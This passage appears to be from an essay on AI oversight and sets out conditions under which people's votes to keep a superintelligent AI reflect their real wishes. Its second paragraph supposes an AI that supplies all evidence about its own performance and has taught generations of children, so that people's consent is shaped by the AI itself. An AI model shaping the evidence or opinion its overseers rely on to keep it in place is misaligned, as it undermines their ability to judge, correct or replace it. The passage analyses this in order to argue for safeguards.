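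Nobody could measure m for a superintelligence, so people would have to judge from the circumstances whether m was likely to be small. They would need evidence that the AI had not produced or selected, such as human inspections, and some citizens who had had little exposure to the AI. They would also need rules and dates that neither the AI nor its rivals had chosen, and similar limits on the rivals' influence. Human inspectors would have to be able to take over, so that people had a real choice.

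An AI could plausibly meet these conditions if it had spent ten years reading laboratory sensors while human inspectors kept their skills and some regions had no contact with it. A "retain" verdict would then be evidence that people still wanted the arrangement. If the AI had taught two generations of children and supplied all the evidence about its own performance, even unanimous votes to keep it in five assemblies would be almost no evidence of whether people wanted it.
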